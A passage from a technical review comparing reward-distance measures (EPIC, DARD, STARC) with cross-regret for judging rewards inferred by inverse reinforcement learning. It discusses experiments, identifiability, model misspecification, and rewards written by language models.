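| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Ranking the four learned rewards by distance gives the same order under all three coverage distributions, and this order matches the order of their returns in the original maze. Four items would match a given order by chance once in 24 times. But the regression and preference rewards are nearly tied on return (the 95% interval for regression runs from −6.3 to −4.7), and they swap places when the wall moves. So the result shows only one clear separation, between the two rewards with small distances and good policies and the two with large distances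 and bad policies.

That separation also held in the second maze, which is more impressive because Gleave and colleagues computed every distance from transitions in the original maze. A policy trained there runs into the moved wall, but the distances still identified which rewards would produce good policies after retraining in the second maze.

Among the bad rewards, distance is a poor predictor of how badly the policies perform. Under mixed coverage, the state-only AIRL reward has a correlation of 0.67 with the true reward after canonicalization, and the state-and-action version has a correlation of −0.60. Policies trained on the two rewards did about equally badly, even though a correlation of 0.67 would count as substantial agreement in many fields.

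Gleave and colleagues also measured distance and regret at intermediate points while the rewards were still being learned, and the two followed each other closely. This adds many data points, but they are not independent. Distance and regret both tend to fall as a reward improves, so they would move together even if distance poorly predicted differences in regret between finished rewards.

### What the accompanying policies concealed

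As mentioned earlier, the state-only AIRL reward's accompanying policy did well, but policies trained from scratch on that reward failed. The state-and-action version showed the same pattern. Its accompanying policy earned −5.05 in the original maze, slightly better than the average for policies trained on the true reward, while policies trained from scratch on the state-and-action reward earned −30.7.

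An analyst who judged these rewards by watching the accompanying policies would have approved both, although their EPIC distances were high enough to indicate a problem, even under expert coverage. This is the experiment's strongest practical argument for reward distance, because the accompanying policy is the easiest thing to inspect.

Results from AIRL vary a lot between runs, so Gleave and colleagues trained five and kept the one with the highest true return. This selection also gave the AIRL rewards an advantage they would not have with real data, where the true reward is unknown.

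### Coverage and the Mirage reward

Changing the coverage distribution changed each learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward by less than a factor of two. Under random coverage, the state-only AIRL reward was about eight times as far from the true reward as the preference reward was, and under expert coverage it was about five times as far. Switching from random to expert coverage reduced the same ratio from 22 to 1.5 for the distance based on episode returns, and from 96 to 2 for the method that searches for the closest shaped and rescaled copy.

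Some of this stability may come from the training data. Gleave and colleagues trained the regression and preference rewards on the same kinds of transitions they used for the comparison, so they measured distance where those rewards were most accurate.

Four deliberately poor coverage distributions had larger effects. One confined the agent to a small square away from the goal. Under it, the regression reward, which produces nearly expert policies, had a distance of 0.705, about what an unrelated reward would have. The preference reward had the smallest distance. Another distribution used an agent that goes to the corner opposite the goal, and it reversed the order of the two AIRL rewards. A third drew the parts of each state and next state independently from a normal distribution. The order of the rewards stayed the same, but the distances narrowed to between 0.40 and 0.63 because most of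 the transitions were physically impossible.

Mirage is identical to the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the true goal. An agent that acts at random rarely reaches that spot, and an expert heading for the goal is even less likely to reach it. Under expert coverage, Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.00005, the same as the estimated distance between the true reward and itself. Policies trained on Mirage scored −30.4, compared with −5.2 for policies trained on the true reward. Under random coverage, Mirage was closer to the true reward than any learned reward was.

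Mixed coverage exposed the problem, raising the distance to 0.397. The expert's actions took the agent around the wall and the random actions took it off the direct path, so it sometimes reached the spot. Gleave and colleagues point out that any black-box test of a reward, including training a policy on it, is informative only about the transitions it visits. Training revealed the problem with Mirage because the agents had a reason to find the spot.

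A wide confidence interval around the estimated distance can be a warning sign. Under random coverage, the 95% interval for Mirage ran from 0.0035 to 0.035, while the intervals for the learned rewards stayed within 1% of their means. The width of Mirage's interval suggests that a few rarely sampled transitions account for most of the difference. Under expert coverage there was no such warning, because Mirage's interval was as close to zero as the true reward's.

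### Where impossible transitions mattered

Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD in the bouncing-ball task and in a version of the Reacher robot arm, repeating everything from data collection to policy training five times. They changed Reacher so that neighbouring transitions had clearly different rewards, which DARD requires, so the task suits their method. The results for Reacher include returns, where higher is better:

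| Reward | EPIC, random coverage | EPIC, expert coverage | DARD, random coverage | DARD, expert coverage | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped copy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Shaped copy, noise on impossible transitions | 0.529 | 0.221 | 0 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Regression | 0.182 | 0.175 | 0.050 | 0.184 | 82.3 |
| Preferences | 0.165 | 0.170 | 0.064 | 0.251 | 32.8 |

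EPIC placed the preference reward slightly closer to the true reward than the regression reward, although policies trained on the preference reward earned less than half the return. Wulfe and colleagues treat this as a failure of EPIC to predict returns. But the difference in distance was only about 1.5 standard errors across repetitions under random coverage and less than one under expert coverage, so it is safer to conclude that EPIC failed to distinguish the two rewards than that it reliably ranked them in the wrong order. DARD ranked them correctly under both coverage distributions, with differences of more than three standard errors.

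DARD's values are still hard to interpret on their own. Under random coverage, a reward as good as the true one had a distance of 0.050, and a much worse reward had a distance of 0.064. Under expert coverage, the good reward's distance was 0.184, almost three times the bad reward's distance under random coverage, so no fixed threshold would have separated good rewards from bad ones under both kinds of coverage.

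In the bouncing-ball task, policies trained on the regression reward earned 12.0, although EPIC had put this good reward at a distance of about 0.69 from the true reward. Policies trained on the preference reward earned 10.8, and DARD correctly placed that reward further from the true one, at 0.110 against 0.028 for regression. Policies trained on the true reward itself earned the least, 9.6, while those trained on a shaped copy of it, at a distance of 0 under both EPIC and DARD, earned 12.0. Shaping can make an optimal policy easier to find, and training on the unshaped reward had evidently not found one. Reward distances ignore shaping by design, so they cannot predict its effect on a trained policy's performance.

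To cover a wider range of similarity, Wulfe and colleagues generated 128 random rewards for Reacher and trained a policy on each. Each reward was a weighted sum of a penalty for distance from the goal, a penalty for large actions, and a bonus or penalty for reaching the goal. Policies trained on rewards with small DARD distances generally earned high returns, but both distance and return depended heavily on whether reaching the goal earned a bonus or a penalty. If it earned a penalty, the policy learned to stay away from the goal. Much of the relationship therefore comes from this one feature, which an analyst could read directly from the reward.

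Distance mispredicted return in some cases in this test. Some rewards had a small distance but a low return because they consisted almost entirely of the goal bonus, so the agent got little guidance on the way to the goal. According to Wulfe and colleagues, such policies succeed with longer training. Other rewards had a large distance but a high return, though only under random coverage. These rewards barely penalized large actions. A random agent takes large actions all the time, so the penalty dominated the comparison, but a trained agent takes them only for the first few steps, before it reaches the goal and stops.

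Wulfe and colleagues also ran tests in the maze that Gleave and colleagues had used. For a regression reward, DARD gave distances of 0.195 under random coverage and 0.480 under expert coverage, while EPIC gave 0.015 and 0.034. When they made each time step five times as long, so that neighbouring transitions differed more, the DARD distances fell to 0.016 and 0.048.

EPIC did so well in the maze partly because the true reward there depends only on the current state and action. The learned rewards therefore mostly ignore the next state, so pairing states that no action connects does little harm. The learned rewards also contained hardly any shaping, and a plain Pearson distance without canonicalization gave nearly the same figures as EPIC. The maze was therefore an easy case for EPIC, and rewards inferred with other methods may be much harder.

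Even in this easy case, a small distance did not guarantee a small loss. The regression reward was at an EPIC distance of only 0.015 from the true reward, but policies trained on it earned −8.0 in the repeat experiment, compared with −4.7 for policies trained on the true reward. Wulfe and colleagues could not exactly reproduce the earlier returns for learned rewards, so some of the loss may come from training.

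### A comparison of 223 measures

Skalse and colleagues avoided the problem of failed training by using environments small enough for a planning algorithm to solve. Each had 32 states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.95. Each action could lead to about five next states on average, with the rest practically impossible. The researchers generated 192 such environments and compared 49,152 pairs of rewards.

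They drew two random rewards, R₁ and R₂, then moved from R₁ to R₂ in 16 equal steps, comparing R₁ with the reward at each step. Pairs drawn independently would all have had similar distances, because random rewards are nearly always close to uncorrelated. For each pair, they averaged the cross-regret in the two directions. They then correlated this average with each of 223 measures, which combined different canonicalizations, rescalings and ways of measuring the final distance.

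Besides the Euclidean (L₂) norm, the combinations used the L₁ norm, which adds up absolute values, and the L∞ norm, which is the single largest absolute value. A selection of the results shows how much each step contributes:

| Canonicalization | Norm for rescaling | Norm for distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | L₂ | 0.304 |
| None | L₂ | L₂ | 0.618 |
| EPIC | None | L₂ | 0.122 |
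| EPIC | L₂ | L₂ | 0.778 |
| DARD | L₂ | L₂ | 0.782 |
| VAL | L₂ | L₂ | 0.856 |
| VAL | L₁ | L₁ | 0.873 |

Rescaling is necessary for a strong correlation with regret. Without it, canonicalized rewards did worse than raw ones, and even VAL with the L₂ norm reached a correlation of only 0.146. Among rescaled rewards, removing shaping (as EPIC does) raised the correlation from 0.618 to 0.778, and VAL, which also removes S′-redistribution, raised it to 0.856. A linear fit would explain about 61% of the variation in regret with EPIC, 73% with VAL and 76% with VAL using L₁ norms.

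The choice of norms can matter more than the choice of canonicalization. Skalse and colleagues found that EPIC's correlation fell to 0.052 when they rescaled with an L∞ norm weighted by transition probabilities and then measured distance with an unweighted one. This is probably because impossible transitions have no weight in the rescaling but full weight in the distance. The distance is the largest difference among 4,096 transitions, about five sixths of which practically never happen. VAL gives an action the same value whatever the next state, so it has no separate values for impossible transitions. Its correlation was at least 0.70 with every rescaling norm.

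Well-chosen norms also narrow the gap between methods. EPIC reached 0.830 with weighted L₁ norms. DARD reached 0.861 with an L₁ norm for rescaling and a weighted one for distance, slightly above VAL with L₂ norms. The highest figure, 0.876, came from a variant of VAL that removes only shaping, also with a weighted norm. Skalse and colleagues suggest that weighting by transition probabilities may have much the same effect as removing S′-redistribution.

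VAL beat EPIC's canonicalization in 40 of the 42 combinations of norms. Eight of the ten best measures also use VAL, but that count overstates its advantage. For VAL, the weighted and unweighted versions of the L₁ and L₂ norms differ only by a constant factor, so the eight are two distinct measures, each counted four times.

These correlations come from favourable conditions. Skalse and colleagues knew the dynamics exactly and found optimal policies, neither of which is usual with recordings of people. Distance and regret also tend to rise together over the 16 steps between two rewards, so the correlation of 0.856 covers pairs that range from nearly identical to unrelated. The relationship is likely to be weaker for an analyst choosing among a few broadly similar rewards.

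### Rewards written by language models

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) provides a test with broadly similar rewards. In iterative reward design, a language model writes a reward function as code, a training program uses it to produce policies, and the model revises the code based on the results. The study mainly compares methods, but it also measures how far the generated rewards are from the reference reward that comes with each task, which the language model never sees.

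The researchers ran four methods ten times each, with five rounds of revision, on ten robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark and four movement tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. After each round, they computed the EPIC distance between the best reward so far and the reference reward, using 1,024 transitions made by a competent policy. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between this distance and the rank of the benchmark score within each task. Spearman correlation compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1.

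| | Meta-World | MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance, generated rewards | About 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.45 |
| Typical distance, random rewards | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Spearman correlation of distance with benchmark rank | −0.08 | +0.08 |

The generated rewards were much closer to the reference than random ones. A distance of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of 0.92 between canonical rewards, and a distance of 0.65 to a correlation of 0.16. Yet the distance was practically no help in predicting which generated reward would score higher. On individual tasks the Spearman correlation was as strong as 0.4 in either direction, but the positive and negative correlations cancelled out overall.

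Although the search improved the policies, revision did not bring the rewards closer to the reference either. On Meta-World, the average distance rose slightly for every method. The distance fell significantly in one of 40 method-task combinations and rose significantly in ten, which is more than chance would explain. On MuJoCo, revision brought the rewards closer for only one of the four methods, mainly because that method's first rewards for two tasks had been little better than random.

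### Why distance did not rank the candidates

Competent policies visit a narrow set of transitions. Meta-World's scripted policies go more or less straight to the target, so the comparison covered few states off a successful path. But whether an untrained agent learns depends largely on the reward in states that a competent policy never enters. For the same reason, comparing rewards on expert transitions in the maze did not reveal how Mirage differed.

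The candidates may also have been too similar to show a strong correlation. In the random environments, EPIC distance had a correlation of 0.78 with regret across a wide range of rewards. If the distances were spread only a fifth as widely, with the same scatter around the trend, the correlation would fall to about 0.24. The averages of 0.2 to 0.3 on Meta-World suggest a narrow spread, although individual rewards must vary more than the averages do.

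The analysis included only the best reward from each round, the one the method kept, which narrows the range further. In one round on a button-pressing task, eight generated rewards led to success rates from 0% to 89%. Distance might have separated the best of these from the failures, but the comparison left the failures out. Several Meta-World tasks were also close to solved, so their scores were nearly equal and ranking them mostly reflects noise.

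Limited training probably mattered as well. Each policy trained for a million steps with a standard algorithm at default settings. The researchers say they kept this setup modest because a stronger algorithm solves several of the tasks under almost any reasonable reward. The benchmark score therefore depends on how quickly an agent can learn from a reward, which shaping strongly affects. As in the bouncing-ball task, rewards that differ only by shaping can score differently despite an EPIC distance of 0.

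Finally, the benchmark score differs from regret under the reference reward. On Meta-World, the score is the share of episodes in which the robot meets the success criterion at least once, while the reference reward gives credit for reaching, grasping and placing at every step. On MuJoCo, the score is a physical quantity such as distance travelled, while the reference reward for several tasks also penalises effort. A generated reward that ignores effort could score well on distance travelled despite being further from the reference reward. Even a perfect predictor of regret under the reference reward might therefore rank the candidates differently from the benchmark.

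The study does not measure how much each of these causes contributed. Measuring this would require broader coverage, the discarded candidates, longer training and returns under the reference reward. For now, the result is evidence against using EPIC distance to choose among plausible rewards for a short training run, and much weaker evidence against the link between distance and the regret of optimal policies.

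The contrast with random rewards supports a more limited use of distance, which is to distinguish rewards written for a task from rewards unrelated to it. This works if the coverage includes the transitions that matter and the rewards have meaningful values on every transition in the calculation. Mirage appeared identical to the true reward because the coverage left out transitions that matter, and the bouncing-ball regression reward appeared unrelated to the true reward because it lacked meaningful values on some of the transitions used. Random rewards are also an easy standard to beat, since almost any reward that favours progress towards the goal will be closer to the reference. A reward for a different task in the same environment would be a harder and more informative comparison.

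## Why the two measures disagree, and which one to use

Reward distance and cross-regret can conflict in two ways. Two rewards can be far apart even though each one's optimal policy loses little under the other, as with person P's two sessions. They can also be close together but have different optimal policies, sometimes with large regret. Each conflict has several possible causes, and a short calculation can usually identify the right one.

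### Far apart, but little lost

The rewards from P's two sessions, R1 = (1, 0.5, 0) and R2 = (1, 0, 0.5), have an EPIC distance of 0.5 and a cross-regret of 0. The rewards differ only on B and C, which no optimal policy chooses while A is available.

To check whether the difference could matter, the analyst can remove A and repeat the calculation. B is now the best option under R1 and C under R2. Each is worth 0.5 under the reward that favours it and 0 under the other, and the return range is now 0.5, so the cross-regret rises from 0 to 1 in both directions. In a larger environment, the analyst can block the optimal actions one at a time and recalculate. If cross-regret stays low throughout, the distance probably reflects something that hardly affects behaviour, such as an S'-redistribution, which EPIC counts as a difference.

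A difference between the inferred rewards that could matter may still not reflect a change in P's preferences. Suppose P chose A every time in both sessions, and the algorithm assumes an optimal agent. The choices show that A is at least as good as B and C, but not how B compares with C. The algorithm still has to output a number for each option, and those numbers come from its prior assumptions or starting values, so the distance of 0.5 compares two arbitrary outputs.

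Occasional choices of other options provide some evidence, but often not much. In the ten-choice sessions described earlier, P chose A eight times in each session, and chose B the other two times in the first session and C the other two times in the second. The best-fitting Boltzmann reward makes the first session's choices only four times as likely as the best-fitting one that gives B and C the same value. Someone indifferent between B and C would have a one-in-eight chance of choosing B both times in one session and C both times in the other.

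To check whether the data determine a difference, the analyst can therefore refit each reward with the disputed values forced to be equal and see how much worse the fit becomes. If the fit barely changes, the analyst should not report the difference as a finding about P. The best remedy is to offer P a choice between B and C without A.

A real difference between two rewards can also have no effect in a particular environment. Gleave and colleagues give an example with two rewards for a three-by-three grid, Path and Cliff, whose EPIC distance is 0.27. If the agent always moves in the direction it chooses, the two rewards have the same optimal policy, which goes through the middle row. Under Cliff, however, falling from that row carries a penalty of 4. If the agent is likely enough to slip, the optimal policy for Cliff instead goes along the top row, which carries a penalty of 1. Ignoring discounting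 and whatever follows a fall, the top row is better once the chance of falling exceeds one in four.

An analyst can look for such cases by recalculating cross-regret with different transition probabilities, such as a 5%, 10% and 30% chance of slipping. If the optimal policies differ at a plausible chance of slipping, the reward distance was a useful warning.

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives a more extreme example. An expert earns 1 for every step spent in state 1 and nothing in state 0, and the inferred reward is the exact negative of this. The expert is observed in two environments. In one, actions don't affect where the agent goes, and in the other, one action in state 0 slightly lowers the chance of reaching state 1. Because the expert also gets a bonus for random behaviour, it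 hardly reacts to such a small effect, so its behaviour is nearly optimal under the reversed reward too. In a new environment where the agent can choose to stay in state 1 or leave it, an agent that maximizes the reversed reward earns 4.5 less than the maximum of 9.5 under the true reward, and no policy earns less.

An analyst can detect this problem in advance by checking the return range. If the small effect is 0.01 and the discount factor is 0.9, the choice of policy changes the true return by only about 0.025, out of about 7.25. Cross-regret between optimal policies is 1 in that environment because it divides by the range, whereas the unscaled loss and the behaviour of noisy agents both suggest that the rewards agree. An environment with a tiny return range is a poor place to compare the rewards.

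### Close together, but different choices

The optimal policy chooses A under the reward (1, 0.98, 0) and B under (0.98, 1, 0), but the two rewards are close by both measures, with an EPIC distance of 0.017 and a cross-regret of 0.02 in each direction. Checking whether the optimal policies match is misleading here. If two people with these rewards chose between A and B by the Boltzmann model with β = 4, one would choose A 52% of the time and the other 48%. An analyst would need nearly 2,500 choices from each person to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

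Removing the third option raises both measures to their maximum, as removing A did for P's two sessions. The last column of the table shows the loss before it is divided by the return range.

| Rewards | Options available | EPIC distance | Cross-regret, each direction | Unscaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 and R2 | A, B, C | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| R1 and R2 | B, C | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Near-tie | A, B, C | 0.017 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
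| Near-tie | A, B | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |

Both measures rescale the rewards to fit the remaining options. Once C is removed, the gap of 0.02 between A and B is the only difference left, so it fills the whole scale. The unscaled loss shows that the stakes have not changed. An analyst can identify a near-tie by comparing this loss with the range over a wider set of options and with the estimation error.

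If the distance is small but the cross-regret is large, poor coverage is the first explanation to check. For example, with only 1% of the weight on A, the distance between R1 and person Q's reward, R3 = (0.5, 1, 0), is 0.15, although their cross-regret is 0.5. To check coverage, one can run both optimal policies, add the transitions they make to the coverage distribution and recalculate the distance. If these transitions receive half the total weight, the distance between R1 and R3 rises from 0.15 to 0.54. This takes little extra work, because anyone who has calculated cross-regret already has both policies. This check would also have exposed the Mirage reward.

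Rewards with large values that no policy can influence produce the same pattern even when coverage is complete. In the earlier game of chance, two rewards both gave about 100 for a win and −100 for a loss but ranked the options differently. This can be checked by averaging each action's reward over its possible next states before comparing, as VAL does. If the distance then rises sharply, the rewards were similar mostly because they gave similar values to chance outcomes.

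Inferred rewards deserve particular suspicion in such cases. Choices in that game show only how much better one option is than the other on average, so many different values for winning and losing would explain them equally well. If two algorithms both infer 100 and −100, the agreement must come from other data, in which choices did affect the odds, or from an assumption that both algorithms share, and it is evidence about the people only if it comes from the data.

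### What behaviour can determine

Some of these conflicts would remain even with unlimited data, because behaviour only partly determines the reward. How much it determines depends on how the person chooses. The table gives Skalse and Abate's results for an analyst who observes the complete policy, has the correct behavioural model, and uses the reward in the environment where the behaviour took place.

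| Behaviour observed | Determines all optimal policies? | Determines the policy ordering? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, using every action that ties for best | Yes | No, with rare exceptions |
| Optimal, but possibly leaving out some tied actions | No | No, with rare exceptions |
| Boltzmann | Yes | Yes |

One exception is a single choice between two options, where knowing the better one settles the whole ordering.

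Optimal behaviour therefore gives only limited information about cross-regret. If P always chooses A and Q always chooses B, and each would sometimes choose any option that tied for best, their cross-regret is not 0, but their choices do not show how large it is. For example, P's choices fit both R1 and R2, but choosing B for P gives a regret of half the return range under R1 and the full range under R2.

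The recordings may also leave out some states. Skalse and colleagues show that an optimal agent's paths allow rewards to vary greatly, though not arbitrarily, in states that the agent could reach but does not visit. A Boltzmann agent has some chance of taking any action, so with enough data it visits everything it can reach. Its paths determine the reward up to potential shaping, S'-redistribution and the values of unreachable transitions.

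None of these remaining ambiguities affects cross-regret under the same dynamics and discount factor. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for differences in value between policies.

These results assume unlimited data. With R1 and β = 4, about 24% of ten-choice sessions would contain only A, and such a session gives no more information about how B compares with C than optimal behaviour does.

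Observing less skilled people can help to narrow down the possible rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti et al., 2024) studies an analyst who observes an optimal expert and others with the same goal, and who knows a limit on how far each of the others falls short of optimal. Suppose P always chooses A, which is worth 1. An apprentice with the same goal always chooses B, and the analyst knows that B is worth at most 0.5 less than A. Then B must be worth at least 0.5, which rules out R2 but leaves the value of C open. An apprentice who copied P exactly would add no information. The analyst must know the limit in advance, which is a strong requirement for ordinary recordings.

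### Learning from someone who is still learning

People are often still learning what they like while an analyst observes them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) proves that for such a person, low policy regret can be easy to achieve while a small reward distance is impossible. In the paper's model, a learner repeatedly takes an action and sees the reward. A predictor sees only the actions and guesses the reward function at each step. The learner is "no-regret", meaning that its average loss per step, compared with the best policy, shrinks to zero over time.

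A crude predictor is enough for low regret. It assigns reward 1 to the learner's last action and 0 to all others, so anyone who acts on its guesses repeats the learner's choices one step late. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, their total loss is at most the learner's plus 1 for the first guess. With several states, the predictor stores the last action in each, and the extra loss is at most 1 per state.

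No predictor can guarantee a small distance. Suppose the learner always chooses A. This learner has no regret whether the rewards of A, B and C are (1, 0, 0) or (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The Euclidean distance between these rewards is 0.82, so any guess is at least 0.41 from one of them, however long the predictor observes the learner.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure the distance between raw reward numbers, but canonicalizing the rewards first would not make distance a good predictor of regret. A learner who always chooses A has no regret under either R1 or R2, but the EPIC distance between R1 and R2 is 0.5, so by the triangle inequality any guess at the reward is at least 0.25 from one of them.

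The outcome changes if the learner gradually settles into Boltzmann behaviour and the predictor knows β. The predictor can then count how often each action occurs, take the logarithms of these frequencies and divide by β. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of this method shrinks to zero, once a convention fixes the reward's overall level. The error shrinks slowly when some choices are rare, and its bound contains a factor of one over the smallest choice probability. This factor is about 63 for option C under R1 with β = 4.

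The theorem shows that low regret is easier to achieve, but not that it is the right target. Abdel Sadek and colleagues themselves warn that knowing only the best action may have little practical use, for instance when the reward must guide behaviour in a different environment.

### When the model of behaviour is wrong

Some errors in the behavioural model affect reward distance but not cross-regret between optimal policies. Skalse and Abate prove that when an analyst wrongly assumes Boltzmann behaviour, the inferred reward still has the right optimal policies if the person takes every action with positive probability and the best actions with the highest probability. The inferred reward gives the right policy ordering only if the person is a Boltzmann agent, although the analyst may have the wrong β.

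For example, suppose P's true reward is R1, and P chooses A 80% of the time and picks at random otherwise. B and C then occur equally often, so a Boltzmann inference gives them the same value. The EPIC distance between the inferred reward and R1 is 0.26, but the cross-regret is 0. If P's true reward in the second session is R2 and P chooses the same way, the inference gives the same reward. The distance between the two inferred rewards is then 0, although the true rewards are 0.5 apart.

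Neither measure is safe if the analyst has the wrong discount factor. In the earlier example, where an agent earns 1 for each step that ends in state Y instead of X, shaping that was harmless at one discount factor reversed the reward at another. With a larger potential, a tiny error has the same effect. Suppose the true discount factor is 0.9 and the potential is 200 at Y and 0 at X. The agent behaves the same way with or without this shaping, but for an analyst who assumes 0.91, what remains of it is

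(0.9 − 0.91) × 200 = −2

for each step that ends in Y. Under the assumed discount factor, the shaped reward is therefore equivalent to −1 per step in Y, the opposite of the unshaped one. The analyst infers the same reward whichever of the two is true. Since opposite rewards are at distance 1, the inferred reward must be at least 0.5 away from one of them.

The same argument applies when the transition probabilities are slightly wrong. If an action leads to x or y with equal probability, rewards of −99 for x and 101 for y average 1. If the probability of x is really 0.51, they average −1.

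Skalse and Abate prove that any difference in discount factor or dynamics, however small, allows errors of this size, except in environments where actions have no effect and the discount factor is therefore irrelevant. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they had suggested that nearly correct parameters would presumably give rewards with similar optimal policies and orderings. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they conclude instead that very mild errors in the behavioural model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

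These theorems describe the worst case, which requires extreme rewards. The example above needs a potential 200 times as large as the reward itself, which an algorithm that favours small or simple rewards is unlikely to produce. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit how large rewards can be, and give conditions under which a reward inferred from a single expert remains nearly optimal after a small change in the dynamics. Their results are compatible with the worst-case theorems because the limit rules out the enormous redistributions that those theorems rely on.

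Skalse and Abate also prove that an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can lead to a completely wrong reward. The proof uses Boltzmann agents with tiny rewards. Such an agent behaves almost randomly, and so does one with the opposite reward, so a few chance events can reverse the inference. They acknowledge that such rewards may be unlikely. An analyst can check for this problem by multiplying the inferred return range by β. If the product is close to zero, the direction of the reward is unreliable, and rescaling the reward before calculating a distance will hide this.

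An analyst comparing two datasets should infer both rewards with the same discount factor and dynamics, then repeat the procedure with other plausible values. If the rewards disagree only when they are inferred under different assumptions, the disagreement is not evidence that the people in the two datasets differ.

### The case for each measure

Gleave and colleagues favour distance because, when a reward is tested by training a policy, a good reward can look bad if training fails, and a bad one can look good if the test environment never exposes its faults. Exact planning in a small environment avoids training failures, but the environment may still not expose a bad reward's faults, as removing A showed.

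In the STARC paper, Skalse and colleagues also object to testing a learned reward on held-out data. Such a test shows only that the reward is accurate for that data, and optimizing the reward takes the agent to situations the data may not cover. They add that results from trained policies cannot support general theorems. They therefore want a distance that is small exactly when worst-case regret is small. This standard is the most demanding, and it counts disagreements between policies that perhaps nobody will ever follow.

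Work on apprenticeship learning, in which a machine learns a task from an expert, focuses on the policy instead. Bajgar and colleagues aim for a policy whose regret, its loss compared with the optimal policy, is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. They request the demonstrations likely to reveal the most about that regret, and offer a separate method for when the reward itself is of interest.

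*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) makes a similar choice for situations with several agents. It looks for a reward that leads to approximately the same best responses as an agent's true reward, instead of trying to recover that reward exactly. Even this weaker goal can be impossible if the analyst sees the agents follow only one fixed pair of policies.

### Choosing by use

Cross-regret, scored under the reward of the person the machine will serve, is the better measure if the machine will imitate someone in the environment where the recordings took place. Skalse and Abate note that for imitation it is not fundamentally important whether the inferred preferences are the person's true ones. P's two sessions agree for this purpose, since the machine would choose A under the reward inferred from either. A large distance is still a reason to ask whether A will always be available.

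If the reward will guide decisions in other environments, the analyst should calculate cross-regret in every environment that seems likely and report the largest value. An EPIC distance with broad coverage can supplement this when nobody can list the environments in advance. Neither calculation can compensate for data that leave the reward undetermined, so the choice of recordings matters as much as the choice of measure.

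Recordings from two environments with different dynamics can determine the reward up to a constant, because shaping and redistribution that fit one environment generally do not fit the other. The example with the reversed reward shows that a slight difference between the environments is not enough when data are limited. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore use an angle to measure how much two environments differ, not just whether they do.

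*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a method for collecting data. The analyst has a fixed set of environments and can ask an expert for demonstrations in any of them. The method first cycles through all the environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then chooses whichever one would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. Villin and colleagues judge the result by the largest loss in any environment in the set, and prove that this loss shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward.

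The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the analyst knows how noisy the expert is. For environments outside the set, some error may remain no matter how much data the analyst collects. Most existing recordings of people come from a single environment, so an analyst who cannot collect more should make only modest claims about transfer.

If a system will optimize the reward strongly, cross-regret gives the right answer only when the optimization is complete and the model of the environment is accurate. An agent that stops early can do much worse, as the worst-case regret of 0.75 between P's two sessions showed. In a small environment, the analyst can calculate worst-case regret directly instead of relying on a distance with unknown constants. Expected return is linear in a policy's occupancy measure, so finding the most damaging permitted change of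 policy is a linear program. With 100 states and four actions, it has 800 variables, which ordinary software can handle. In larger environments, the analyst can use a STARC distance instead, with coverage that includes the states optimized policies visit.

To explain what someone values, the comparison has to include options the person rarely chooses, so reward distance is the natural measure. A cross-regret of 0 between P's two sessions does not show that P felt the same about B and C on both days. But the distance should include only differences that the data determine. If P never chose between B and C, we can conclude that the sessions agree about A, but not whether they agree about how B compares with C.

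Explaining values also depends most on assumptions that a good fit cannot confirm. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, points out that two methods can produce the same policy while giving "reward" different meanings. If the model leaves out something that affects the person's choices, the inferred reward can include its effect. For example, a driver who avoids a road because they wrongly believe it is closed will appear to dislike it. Adding a constant to every step's reward is harmless only if the person cannot affect how long the episode lasts, since otherwise the constant makes longer or shorter trips more attractive. Before interpreting a distance as a difference in values, an analyst should check that both inferences used the same states, available options and treatment of trip length.

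## Comparing rewards from different people, sessions and datasets

To judge whether a person's reward is stable, an analyst has to compare the distance between rewards from that person's sessions with the distance between rewards from different people. The rewards from person P's two sessions are 0.5 apart. If rewards from different people are usually 0.9 apart, P's two rewards are unusually similar. If the usual distance is 0.4, P's two rewards differ more than rewards from different people usually do.

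Brain researchers already make this kind of comparison. *Reliability of energy landscape analysis of resting-state functional MRI data* fitted a separate model to each scanning session, then checked whether two models of the same participant differed less than two models of different participants.

### Building the two matrices

The same design works for inferred rewards:

1. Divide each person's data into sessions or random halves, with about the same amount of data in each part.
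2. Infer a reward from each part with the same algorithm and settings.
3. Fix the environment, the discount factor, the coverage distribution and the rule for normalizing regret, and use them for every pair of rewards.
4. Fill one matrix with reward distances and another with cross-regrets.
5. In each matrix, compare the within-person entries (two rewards from one person) with the between-person entries (rewards from two people).

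If ten people each complete two sessions, and each session gives one inferred reward, there are 20 rewards. These form 190 pairs, of which 10 are within-person and 180 are between-person. The cross-regret matrix has two entries per pair, one for each direction.

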